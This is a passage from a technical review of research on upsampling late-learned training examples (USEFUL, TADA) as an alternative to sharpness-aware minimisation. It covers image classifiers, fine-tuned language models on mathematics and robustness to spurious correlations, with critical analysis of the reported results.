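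This explanation is incomplete. Exact copies repeat all of the original noise, yet training on them with SGD gave an error of 4.79%, lower than with variants made using 10, 20 or 30 steps. Of the ten settings tested, only 40, 50 and 60 steps beat plain copying. The diffusion model may introduce flaws that cancel the benefit when a variant is otherwise almost a copy. With SAM, every setting from 20 to 90 steps gave a lower error than the 4.01% from the unchanged data.

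For larger k, Nguyen, Li and colleagues combine variants made with different numbers of steps, such as 40, 50, 70 and 80 for k = 5. On their own, the variants made with 70 or 80 steps did worse than copies under SGD, but the combination gave the 4.42% in the earlier table. This suggests that variety among the versions of an image matters as well as the quality of each one.

### Is the diffusion model necessary?

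A diffusion model adds information that copies cannot, because it has learned from many images outside the training set. Synthetic images might therefore work better than copies because of this extra data rather than the fresh noise.

In the first, Nguyen, Li and colleagues made the same number of variants, but from randomly chosen images instead of late-learned ones. This led to a higher error on both CIFAR datasets. The choice of images therefore matters, and extra information from the diffusion model is not the whole explanation.

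The second comparison altered the extra copies with TrivialAugment instead of a diffusion model. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen change, such as a rotation or a colour shift, at a random strength. Adding altered copies of the late-learned images lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 4.26%, compared with 4.48% for altered copies of all the images. Plain copies had given 4.79%. This supports the view that fresh variation makes extra copies more useful, even without outside images.

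The altered copies also gave a lower error than the best run with diffusion images alone (4.42%), although the two runs may have used different numbers of extra images. Combining the two lowered the error further, to 3.81%, so the diffusion model contributes something beyond simple alterations. But making one diffusion variant of each selected image took about 3.6 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10 and 15.6 hours for Tiny-ImageNet, while the simple alterations take almost no time.

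Mixup and its relative CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, take just as little compute. They usually combine random pairs from the whole dataset, which varies the images without increasing the share of those learned late. One could add upsampling to get both effects, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Mixup in their experiments on wrong labels. For text, the closest equivalent of a synthetic variant is a rephrased example.

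## Results on image classification, compared with sharpness-aware minimisation

The theory behind USEFUL predicts that copying late-learned examples makes ordinary training behave more like SAM, so SAM is the natural comparison. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained networks with SGD and with SAM, each on the original and the upsampled data, and tested them on images from the original distribution.

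### A third of the gap on CIFAR-10

The table gives the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each result is an average over three random seeds, and each run lasted 200 epochs. The last row comes from Nguyen, Li and colleagues.

| Training data | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.07% | 4.23% |
| USEFUL, one extra copy | 4.79% | 4.04% |
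| TADA, one synthetic variant | 4.56% | 3.69% |

Switching from SGD to SAM lowers the test error from 5.07% to 4.23%. Keeping SGD but training with USEFUL lowers it to 4.79%, which closes a third of the gap. Using one synthetic variant per selected image closes about 60% of the gap, and using four closes about 77%, with an error of 4.42%.

A difference of 28 images is more than chance variation between runs would explain, since USEFUL's error had a spread of only 0.05 points. The difference may still be slightly inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues tried six separating epochs and kept the best one, which favours USEFUL if they chose it by test error.

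The SAM baseline is less certain than the SGD one. Nguyen, Li and colleagues list an error of 4.01% for SAM on the same network and dataset. If that is the right baseline, USEFUL closes only about a quarter of the gap between SGD and SAM, and copying does not improve SAM, whose error with USEFUL is 4.04%. But the 4.01% is labelled as original images with zero denoising steps, which could mean either the unchanged dataset or one with plain copies. The SGD figure beside it, 5.07%, is for the unchanged dataset, but the SAM figure is close to the earlier result for plain copies.

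### Where copying beat SAM

USEFUL also improved both SGD and SAM on CIFAR-100, STL-10, CINIC-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. SGD with USEFUL usually had a higher error than SAM, but it had a lower error on STL-10. It also had a lower error than SAM on CIFAR-10 with two other networks, a three-layer perceptron and a small vision transformer.

Longer training may explain part of these exceptions. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so 200 epochs with batches of 128 give about 8,000 updates, compared with about 78,000 on CIFAR-10. USEFUL copies half of the images, which adds about 4,000 updates. SAM increases the computation per update but not the number of updates. If 8,000 updates are too few for SGD to finish learning, some of USEFUL's advantage comes from the extra updates.

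A similar doubt applies to the vision transformer, which has to learn from data much of what is built into a convolutional network. In the conference slides *TADA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 are all between 17% and 20.5%, about four times those of the ResNet-18. A network with errors this high could benefit from many changes to its training.

Nguyen and colleagues combined USEFUL with variants of SAM and stronger augmentation, and reached what they believed were the lowest errors so far for several pairs of network and dataset, including a ResNet-18 on four datasets and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. These records are for particular architectures, and larger networks pretrained on more images make far fewer errors on CIFAR-10.

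### TADA against SAM

The hypothesis behind TADA, as given in the slides, is that synthetic variants of the late-learned images should replicate SAM's benefit without a better optimiser. With a ResNet-18, SGD with TADA reached an error of 20.00% on CIFAR-100 and 30.64% on Tiny-ImageNet, both lower than SAM's on the original data. SAM had the lower error on CIFAR-10.

The largest improvement was 2.8 points, on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper's abstract links this figure to augmenting 30–40% of the data, but the method selects about 60% on Tiny-ImageNet. Under both SGD and SAM, TADA also gave lower errors than USEFUL on CIFAR-10 with two other convolutional networks, VGG19 and DenseNet121, and with the small vision transformer.

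Nguyen, Li and colleagues then used ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They selected about 65% of the images after two epochs and made the variants with Boomerang, an existing diffusion method. For comparison, they used Boomerang on every image. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly.

| Training data | Extra images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
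|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 67.23% | 73.24% |
| USEFUL | 65% | 68.86% | 74.04% |
| Boomerang on all images | 100% | 68.95% | 73.72% |
| TADA with Boomerang | 65% | 69.28% | 74.77% |

TADA did best with both networks, but plain copies, which don't need a diffusion model, account for 1.63 of the 2.05 points it gained with the ResNet-18, or about 80%. They account for about half of its gain with the ResNet-50.

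These runs lasted only 16 epochs, and a network trained that briefly usually still improves with more training, so the number of updates matters more than in the CIFAR experiments. If the enlarged dataset also went through 16 epochs, USEFUL and TADA made as many updates as 26 epochs on the original data would. The comparison with the original data therefore probably overstates the benefit of the choice of images. The comparison with Boomerang on all images is more convincing, because TADA performed better with fewer images and fewer updates. The ImageNet comparison did not include SAM.

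Object detection is a harder test of the idea, because one photograph can contain both easy and difficult objects. The researchers trained YOLOv5m, a detection network, for 300 epochs on MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They called an image late-learned if the network misclassified at least one of its objects at epoch 5, and 75% of the images met this criterion. They made the synthetic versions with InstanceAugmentation, which repaints individual objects.

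They scored the detector by average precision, which rewards it for finding objects without raising false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold. Averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, the score was 44.26 on the original data, 44.92 with USEFUL, 45.75 with InstanceAugmentation on all images and 46.28 with TADA. Here copying images, as USEFUL does, gives only about a third of TADA's gain. They report no spread between runs, so TADA's half-point lead over InstanceAugmentation on all images is weaker evidence than the ImageNet results. The experiment also selected images by misclassification, so it tests the general idea of TADA more than the clustering.

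### The cost of a lower error

SAM needs about twice as much computation as SGD. USEFUL also needs more than SGD, because each epoch contains more images and it requires a short selection run. The table gives the total number of gradient computations relative to 200 epochs of SGD on the original data. SAM's value would be 2 in every row. The figures for TADA are for five versions of each selected image on the CIFAR datasets and four on Tiny-ImageNet, and leave out the computation needed to make the images.

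| Dataset | SGD with USEFUL | SGD with TADA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| CINIC-10 | 1.47 | not tested |
| STL-10 | 1.56 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.60 | 2.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.65 | 2.85 |

USEFUL takes about a sixth to a third less compute than SAM if the separating epoch is already known. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the error by 0.28 points for 0.34 extra units of compute, while SAM lowers it by 0.84 points for one extra unit, so the improvement per extra unit is almost the same. SAM reaches a lower error on this dataset, but USEFUL may still be worthwhile when there isn't enough compute for SAM.

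TADA and SAM were compared using different amounts of compute. In both cases where SGD with TADA had lower error than SAM, it used more gradient computations, by about 35% on CIFAR-100 and 43% on Tiny-ImageNet.

TADA can be kept within SAM's training compute by using fewer versions of each selected image. On CIFAR-10, using four versions instead of five reduces the relative training compute to 1.94 and raises the error only from 4.42% to 4.45%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the best setting within SAM's compute is two versions, which raises the error from 20.00% to 21.13% and from 30.64% to 32.90%, respectively. The reported advantage over SAM therefore comes from runs that used more compute than SAM. A fairer test on CIFAR-100 would train SAM for 270 epochs, or train on the enlarged dataset for about 150.

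Tuning also favoured TADA, because Nguyen, Li and colleagues chose the number of versions separately for Tiny-ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets but kept SAM's distance ρ at 0.1 for all of them. A different ρ might have given SAM a lower error on some of these datasets.

Based on the generation time given earlier, making the images for CIFAR-10 adds 14.4 processor-hours, probably several times what it takes to train one ResNet-18 on that dataset. Extra variants add no generation time, because the researchers save the image every ten steps of a single denoising run and use several of the saved versions. The images can also be reused for every network trained on the same dataset.

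TADA generates few images compared with other uses of diffusion models. The slides list its "data ratio" as 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 10 and 30 for two earlier methods, but 0.3 to 0.6 is the share of images selected. With four or five versions of each, TADA adds 1.2 to 1.8 times the original number of images. This is still far below 10, though it is more than the method that doubles the dataset with one variant of every image.

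### Could any extra images have done the same?

Upsampling makes training longer, so a network might improve just because it receives more updates. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues copied the same number of randomly chosen images, which adds as many updates without favouring late-learned images. USEFUL had a considerably lower error than this random copying. Longer training is therefore not the main reason for USEFUL's gain over SGD, even if it contributes in short runs such as those on STL-10.

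Nguyen, Li and colleagues also compared TADA with adding one synthetic variant of every image, which doubled the dataset. TADA adds variants of only the late-learned images, about 30% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100, and it had a lower error on both datasets. It also made fewer updates and used fewer synthetic images, so neither longer training nor the diffusion model's extra knowledge can explain the lower error.

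Another experiment on CIFAR-10 split the images into two, three or four clusters and varied how many clusters were augmented, starting with the one with the highest loss. Augmenting about 30% of the images gave the lowest error, and much smaller or larger shares gave higher error. This fits the idea of evening out how fast features are learned. Augmenting too few images leaves out many slow-learned features, and augmenting nearly all of them barely changes the balance between fast and slow features.

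Methods that target spurious correlations also give more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of them on CIFAR-10, Just Train Twice (JTT) and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), and both gave a higher error than USEFUL. EIIL uses a first model to divide the data into groups where its predictions relate differently to the labels, then trains a second model to do well in all of them. The higher error is not surprising, because both methods were designed to improve worst-group accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds. The results show that emphasising difficult examples is not enough by itself, and that the selection and the amount of emphasis affect in-distribution accuracy.

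None of these controls compares USEFUL with SGD run for the same number of updates on the original data. Random copying comes close, because over many epochs it spreads the extra updates across images without systematically favouring any.

### Does training end in the same kind of solution?

Networks with similar test error can still differ, so Nguyen and colleagues compared the solutions by sharpness, weight size and how often the network forgot examples during training.

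Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance r in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½·λ·r², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, λ was 53.8 with SGD, 41.8 with SGD and USEFUL, and 12.4 with SAM. A move of length 0.1 in that direction would raise the loss by about 0.27, 0.21 and 0.06 respectively.

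By this measure, USEFUL moves SGD 29% of the way to SAM, close to the third by which it narrows the gap in test error. Results from one network on one dataset are too little evidence to tell whether the two numbers are related. SAM's low value is expected because it aims for flat minima, whereas USEFUL changes sharpness only as a side effect, and its solution is still more than three times as sharp as SAM's. Nguyen and colleagues note that sharpness has several definitions. SGD with USEFUL had a lower value than SAM on another one, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest. But that ratio measures how evenly the curvature is spread over the steepest directions, and is a poor guide to how much curvature there is.

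USEFUL also led to a smaller L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of all the weights) with both SGD and SAM. Researchers often take a small L1 norm as a sign of a sparser solution, one that relies on fewer weights, but that interpretation is uncertain here for two reasons. Weight decay acts 1.3 times as often on the upsampled CIFAR-10 data, which could shrink the weights slightly without changing the features. Also, batch normalisation in a ResNet cancels the scale of most layers, so two networks can compute the same function with weights of different sizes.

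Rescaling the weights also affects sharpness, but in the opposite direction to the norm. If batch normalisation cancels the scale of a layer's weights, halving them makes the curvature along them four times as large, because a step of the same size changes the function more. USEFUL lowered both the weight norm and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so rescaling alone is unlikely to explain the lower sharpness.

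Forgetting scores fell with both SAM and USEFUL, which suggests that the network learned the difficult images sooner and kept classifying them correctly. This supports the claim that both methods help the network learn the features it learns slowly faster relative to the rest. With USEFUL, though, some of the drop is almost automatic, because the network sees each copied image twice per epoch and has less time to forget it.

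If a data change and SAM did the same thing, the data change should help little when added to SAM. In the CIFAR-10 table, USEFUL removes 5.5% of the errors under SGD and 4.5% under SAM. With one variant per selected image, TADA removes about 10% of the errors under SGD and 8% to 13% under SAM, depending on which SAM baseline is correct. Most of the benefit therefore seems to remain under SAM, at least if the 2024 baseline is right. SAM may even out learning only partly and leave room for the data change to do more, or the two may help for partly different reasons. One could separate these explanations by checking whether SAM and the data change correct the same test images.

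### Evidence from other groups

No other research group seems to have published a replication of the image results for USEFUL or TADA. The first version of the USEFUL paper, *Make the Most of Your Data*, has been public since April 2024, and Nguyen, Li and colleagues have released the code for TADA. Independent runs on CIFAR-10 would take little compute and could settle the uncertainty about SAM's error.

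The closest outside support for the general idea of changing the data's composition comes from a 2023 workshop paper. *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias* found that balancing the modes (distinct clusters) of the data distribution reduced simplicity bias more effectively than adding training examples or informative features. Distorting the simple features and searching for a good initialisation also helped. These findings are consistent with the view that composition matters more than quantity, but the paper did not test whether copying late-learned photographs lowers the error on a standard image dataset.

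## Results on fine-tuning language models

SAM roughly doubles the compute needed to train an image classifier, but it lowers the test error. The increase is at least as large for language models, and ordinary SAM does not help in pretraining. Gangavarapu and colleagues therefore tried to get SAM's benefit with less compute by copying late-learned examples and training with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which is a form of Adam with weight decay.

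### What SAM costs and what it gains

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, pretrained transformers on web text. Ordinary SAM gave a slightly higher loss on held-out text than AdamW at every size up to 118 million weights, and at 1.2 billion weights training became numerically unstable. Singh and colleagues name fine-tuning as the main exception, since earlier work found that SAM helps language models there, and note that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance.

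They attribute SAM's failure in pretraining to overconfidence. SAM favours weights around which the loss is flat, and a language model can flatten its loss by becoming overconfident. The curvature of the loss with respect to a token's score is p(1 − p), where p is the token's predicted probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the prediction is right. In a model with 24 million weights, SAM cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 10.6 to 2.7, but the loss rose from 3.69 to 3.71.

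Their alternative, functional SAM (f-SAM), splits the gradient into two factors, one for how the outputs respond to the weights and one for how the loss responds to the outputs. SAM recomputes both at the nearby point, while f-SAM recomputes only the first. With a further correction that scales the uphill move as Adam would, f-SAM lowered the loss from 3.69 to 3.63 in the small model and from 2.63 to 2.61 in the model with 1.2 billion weights.

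These comparisons give both optimisers the same number of steps, although each f-SAM step needs two gradients. For models with 118 million to 1.2 billion weights, AdamW's loss fell by about 0.07 on average for each doubling of compute. Using the extra compute for a larger AdamW run would therefore probably have reduced the loss more than f-SAM did.

When Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2 on MathInstruct, f-SAM took about six times as long as AdamW and used twice the memory. It was expected to take only twice as long, and the implementation or a shortage of memory may explain the difference. The f-SAM run had not finished after six days on four GPUs, so they report only its validation loss, which was lower than AdamW's. This experiment therefore does not show whether copying examples matches f-SAM's accuracy on mathematics problems.

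Copying 38% of the examples makes training about 1.4 times as long, and the method also needs a short run of a small proxy model. Forms of SAM that need less compute would be closer competitors. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) and *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) each propose one for fine-tuning, but Gangavarapu and colleagues did not compare their method with any of these.

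### Learning one direction at a time

The theoretical part of *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* studies in-context regression in a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step. Each prompt contains input-output pairs that follow a linear rule, then a new input whose output the model has to predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the pairs.

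The inputs vary along d perpendicular directions, and λ_i is the variance along direction i. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that gradient descent trains this model to learn one direction at a time, starting with the one with the largest variance. The loss plateaus while one attention head slowly learns the next direction, then drops suddenly.

A single number v_i describes the head that learns direction i. Its value, key and query weights all have size v_i, and its output depends on their product, v_i³. The gradient for each of the three is therefore proportional to v_i². While v_i is small, it follows

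GD: τ·dv_i/dt = λ_i²·v_i²

SAM: τ·dv_i/dt = λ_i²·v_i² − r·λ_i²·v_i, with r = 2ρ/√3

Here τ sets the time scale and ρ is the length of SAM's uphill move. That move is shared equally among the three weights, so each shrinks by ρ/√3, or r/2. The new term follows from (v_i − r/2)² ≈ v_i² − r·v_i. It arises because the output responds less to smaller weights. f-SAM keeps this effect, so the equation should hold for f-SAM as well.

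In the equations of Gangavarapu and colleagues, SAM multiplies GD's speed by 1 − r/v_i, which is below one for every direction and does not depend on λ_i. At equal weights, SAM therefore slows strong and weak directions by the same proportion, although they introduce the result by saying that it slows the simplest features and speeds up complex ones. In the patch model described earlier, SAM did slow the fast feature more, because both features were growing at once and the uphill move went mostly along the fast one.

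In this case, SAM still makes learning more even because of where the early phase ends. The proof assumes that this phase ends at v_i = c·λ_i^(−1/3) for some constant c, so a weaker direction has to reach a larger weight. The weaker direction covers the extra distance when v_i is already large and SAM slows learning only slightly.

### The size of the proved effect

If t_i is the time the model needs for direction i and p_i is that time's share of the total, then evenness is the entropy

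−Σ_i p_i·log p_i

According to the theorem, this entropy is higher under SAM than under GD whenever r is smaller than the starting weight. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, but one can calculate it for an example by solving the equations.

SAM begins at half GD's speed when there are two directions with λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the starting weight is 0.1, c = 1, τ = 1 and r = 0.05.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction | Ratio | Entropy |
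|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 9.0 | 36.8 | 4.09 | 0.495 |
| SAM | 12.8 | 52.2 | 4.07 | 0.497 |

SAM makes learning about 40% slower but hardly more even. If the two learning times were equal, their entropy would be 0.693. A larger ρ cannot make them much more even, because their ratio stays above (1/0.5)² = 4 within the theorem's conditions. The theory requires small starting weights, but smaller weights bring GD's ratio closer to 4 and leave SAM even less to improve.

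In simulations of the full model, the drops in loss looked more evenly spaced under SAM, and its median test loss over 25 runs was lower than GD's. An effect as small as the one in the table would be hard to see in a plot, so most of the difference probably comes from something the theorem leaves out, such as the later part of each drop.

In an appendix, Gangavarapu and colleagues analyse a variant that merges the key and query weights, and find that SAM speeds up learning. They acknowledge that this contradicts the slowdown in their main model and suggest that the variant is too simple. A more likely reason is that they let SAM move only one layer at a time, whereas the slowdown in the main model comes from shrinking several layers together.

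Changing the data has a much larger effect in this model than SAM does. Raising the weaker variance by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.55, lowers the ratio of learning times under GD from 4.09 to 3.37. It also changes the solution, because with long prompts the trained model divides by the variance of the training data. On the original data, its predictions along the weaker direction would therefore be about 9% too small.

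No theorem in the paper covers upsampling. The support again comes from simulation, where GD had more even drops and a lower median test loss on upsampled data than on the original data. The theory gives a reason to amplify weak directions, but very little reason to think that doing so imitates SAM.

### Four models fine-tuned on mathematics

The main experiments used four pretrained models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights, all small by 2026 standards. Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned them on MathInstruct with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training lasted three epochs, with a batch size of 128 and texts of at most 512 tokens. Duplicating the examples the proxy model marked as hard raised the number of updates from about 6,100 to 8,500.

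The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with AdamW as the optimiser.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original data | With copies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 1.2 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 1.8 |
| Gemma3-1B | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.5% | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 37.0% | 56.5% | 57.3% or 58.0% | 0.8 or 1.5 |

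Phi-2 has two values because the paper's tables disagree, as described earlier. The "up to 18%" in the abstract is Gemma's relative gain. Its accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points from a low base. The other models' relative gains were between 1% and 6%.

Adding copies raised 19 of the 24 individual scores, left one unchanged and lowered four. Accuracy rose by about 2.8 points on average on GSM8K, MATH and NumGLUE, which Gangavarapu and colleagues describe as drawn from the original training distribution. It rose by only about one point on SVAMP, DeepMind and MMLU-Math, whose tasks differ from the training data, and most of that gain came from Gemma. This is consistent with upsampling improving in-distribution accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned skills that transfer.

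A score on 1,000 problems has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so single scores aren't very reliable. The averages are more reliable, and all four rose, but gains of around one point are still small relative to the noise. For each model, Gangavarapu and colleagues report the last-epoch checkpoint with the highest average on these same six test sets. This inflates the scores both with and without copies, and could distort the difference between them. Repeated runs with copies varied by up to 1.6 points on one test set. The tables list a spread of zero for nearly all the results without copies, probably because each came from a single run.

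Copying also helped under Muon, which already learned rare items more evenly than Adam in several of the experiments described earlier. On Phi-2, the average rose from 56.5% with AdamW to 57.2% with Muon and 58.0% with Muon and copies. Switching the optimiser and copying examples chosen by the small proxy gained almost the same amount, and doing both gained about twice as much. If both work by evening out learning, neither evens it out completely. They may instead help for unrelated reasons, which results from one model can't rule out.

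### Extra steps and rephrased problems

As the section on finding late-learned examples described, copying random examples left average accuracy almost unchanged, and copying easy ones lowered it. But random copies did raise accuracy on MATH and NumGLUE, where they produced between a quarter and a half of the gain from hard copies on Qwen and Llama. Longer training therefore explains part of the improvement on these two test sets. Random copies slightly lowered accuracy on most of the others, which offset these gains in the average.

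The control does not show what the hard examples have in common. MathInstruct combines 13 sources with very different sizes, formats and solution styles. If the hard cluster comes mostly from a few sources, duplicating it increases their share of the training data, and the models may improve because they see more of a useful format. Selecting hard examples separately within each source would show whether difficulty itself matters.

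Gangavarapu and colleagues also tested a counterpart to TADA's synthetic images. They gave a language model the solution to a hard example and asked it to write a new problem with exactly that solution, then solve the new problem as a check. The table compares average accuracy when they added copies, new problems or both.

| Added examples | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 28.2% | 56.5% |
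| Copies | 55.7% | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| New problems | 53.8% | 29.1% | 56.2% |
| Both | 55.2% | 31.9% | not tested |

New problems alone did worse than copies on all three models, and on Qwen and Phi-2 they did worse than adding nothing. Gangavarapu and colleagues conclude that combining new problems with copies works better than either alone, but this holds only for Llama. Qwen's drop comes entirely from MMLU-Math, where accuracy fell from 28.2% to 22.6%, while the average of its other five scores rose slightly.

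Synthetic variants clearly beat copies on images. One reason the language results differ is that only about half of the new problems fell into the hard cluster, so the rest amplified features that the model learns early anyway. The method also keeps the solutions word for word, so the text that the model learns to produce is still an exact copy. In the theory behind TADA, variants help because they repeat the useful feature with fresh noise. Rewriting the solutions as well would test that theory more closely.

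### Giving high-loss text more weight in pretraining

Fine-tuning can use each example several times, whereas pretraining usually uses each text once. Copying examples in pretraining therefore means repeating text, and a separate run to select examples from trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. Computing example weights during training avoids both problems.

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested such weights on models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. They scale the losses in each batch to a number h between −1 and 1, and give each text a weight proportional to

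exp(s/r), where s = min(h + 1, 1)

In this formula, r controls how strongly the weights differ. With r = 1, every text in the upper half of the loss range counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the easiest one. The weight stops rising at the middle of the range so that outliers do not dominate. Sow and colleagues also tried favouring texts with medium losses and favouring those with the lowest and highest losses, but found that reducing the weight of low-loss texts generally worked best.

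Sow and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with a common minimum, such weights tighten a bound on the training loss as long as no example counts more than twice the average. Duplicating 38% of a dataset stays within that limit, since the copied examples count 1.45 times the average and the others 0.72 times. Their work is the best independent support for the approach of Gangavarapu and colleagues. It supports the practice more than the explanation, because Sow and colleagues attribute the benefit to training less on redundant text and do not measure simplicity bias.

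A more recent result, from *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), points the other way. Li, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of general knowledge, mathematics and code. Their method, LARE, weights each domain in proportion to 1/√(its current loss), so high-loss domains count less. They kept the amount of text from each domain fixed. After 240 billion tokens, accuracy on GSM8K was 46.8%, compared with 29.7% for equal weights, and scores on the other four benchmarks also improved. Each result comes from a single run, but the 17-point gain on GSM8K is far larger than any gain from copying on MathInstruct.

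The two findings are compatible if a high loss means different things in the two settings. A domain's loss depends heavily on how predictable its text is. Even a fluent reader can't guess an arbitrary name in a news story, but most steps of a worked solution follow from the ones before. In a run on seven parts knowledge to one part mathematics, LARE's weight for mathematics settled at about 2.4 times its weight for knowledge, which implies that the loss on knowledge was almost six times as high. So LARE amplified the rarer domain, much as balancing a dataset would, but it did so by favouring low losses. A rule that favoured high losses would have amplified knowledge instead.

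Doubling the weight of mathematics by hand also raised accuracy on general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3% on the MMLU test. High loss alone is therefore a poor reason to amplify text from a mixture of sources, so it matters more that the role of MathInstruct's 13 sources is untested.

### Ignoring the least likely tokens

The strongest evidence against emphasising what a model finds difficult comes from fine-tuning on mathematics, the same setting that Gangavarapu and colleagues used. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) changed the loss on individual tokens. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and its gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If the loss is −p instead, the size is p(1 − p), so a token with p = 0.9 counts almost as much as before, but one with p = 0.05 counts a twentieth as much.

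Four models were fine-tuned on NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five tests was 22.7% with the usual loss and 36.5% with −p as the loss. Keeping the usual loss but ignoring every token with p below 0.2 gave 38.2%. The other three models improved by 4 to 16 points.

The advantage depended on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. On medical questions the two losses did about equally well, and on puzzles unlike anything in pretraining the usual loss was better. Li, Qiu and colleagues explain that the low probability a capable model gives a token is often justified, because solutions contain arbitrary wording and errors, while a model with no relevant knowledge has to learn from every token. In the MathInstruct experiments, Gemma was the weakest model and gained the most from copies. This fits the pattern, but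 four models are too few to establish it.

*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) supports part of each view. Its method compares the score of the correct token with that of its strongest competitor, and reduces the weight of tokens that the model has already mastered and of those it considers very unlikely. On mathematics, this gave the best average on five of six models. Reducing the weight of mastered tokens agrees with Sow and colleagues and with copying hard examples, but copying also amplifies the very unlikely tokens in those examples, which this method gives less weight.

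Hard examples can be worth repeating if their moderately likely tokens are the useful ones. One could test this by duplicating the hard examples while excluding their least likely tokens from the loss. A larger gain from duplication would mean that the unlikely tokens had been limiting it, while the loss of any gain would mean that the model needed to learn those tokens.

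## Robustness to spurious correlations and rare groups

The experiments in the last two sections mostly tested models on data like their training data. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a useful classifier has to recognise birds on any background. The majority groups are the 95% of training images whose background matches the bird, and the minority groups are the rest. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy.

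Minority images lack the feature the network learns first, so amplifying late-learned examples should help. The amplification needed depends on how strong the spurious feature is and how often it matches the label.

### How strong the spurious feature has to be

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature before the core one. If α is the share of training examples in the majority groups, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature, the condition is

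β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c

The spurious feature points to the right label in a share α of the examples and to the wrong one in the rest, so its contributions to the gradient partly cancel, leaving a difference of 2α − 1. On Waterbirds this difference is 0.9, so the background has to be only about 11% stronger than the bird to dominate early training. If backgrounds matched the label in just 70% of the images, the background would have to be 2.5 times as strong as the bird, and at α = 0.5 it could not dominate at any strength.

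The proof covers only the start of training and assumes a very wide network whose weights stay close to their initial values. During this period, the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss of a random guess) on majority examples and above it on minority examples. Early loss therefore distinguishes the groups without group labels.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) had already found the same dependence on group sizes in a two-layer network with a squared loss, in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. In the first steps of training, the core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times the share of examples in the class. The spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared length times the difference between the share of examples that combine the feature with this class and the share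 that combine it with the other class. If the two classes are equally large and have the same correlation, the spurious contribution grows faster than the core one exactly when the condition above holds, with squared lengths as the strengths. The condition has some independent support, since Yang and colleagues belong to the research group behind USEFUL and Fazla and Hashemi work elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also show when a network comes to rely almost entirely on the spurious feature. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variation between examples divided by its length, written R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the core feature. If the minority groups are small, then once the network has learned the best linear fit, the core feature adds at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples. With R_s = 0.1 and R_c = 1, this limit is about 0.14, compared with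 a target output of 1.

Showing each minority example m times lowers the majority fraction from α to α/(α + m·(1 − α)). On Waterbirds, m = 2 reduces the factor 2α − 1 only from 0.90 to 0.81, and the factor doesn't reach zero until m = 19. One extra copy, as in USEFUL, would therefore rarely change which feature the network learns first. Methods designed for worst-group accuracy give the minority much more weight.

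### Balancing groups with and without labels

If every training image has a group label, one can sample each group equally often. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, instead trains on the loss of the worst-performing group. Both methods require someone to know the spurious feature in advance and label it in every image, so other methods infer the groups from a partly trained model.

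JTT makes many copies of the examples that a first model misclassifies, and EIIL applies group DRO to groups it infers from a first model's predictions. SPARE, by Yang and colleagues, clusters the network's outputs within each class after one or two epochs, much as USEFUL does. It chooses the number of clusters by checking how well separated they are.

SPARE then draws each example with probability proportional to (1/cluster size)^λ. With λ = 1, the clusters of a class appear equally often. With λ = 2 and clusters of 950 and 50 examples, the small cluster appears 19 times as often as the large one. How well the clusters separate also determines λ. The dataset stays the same size, so training takes no longer.

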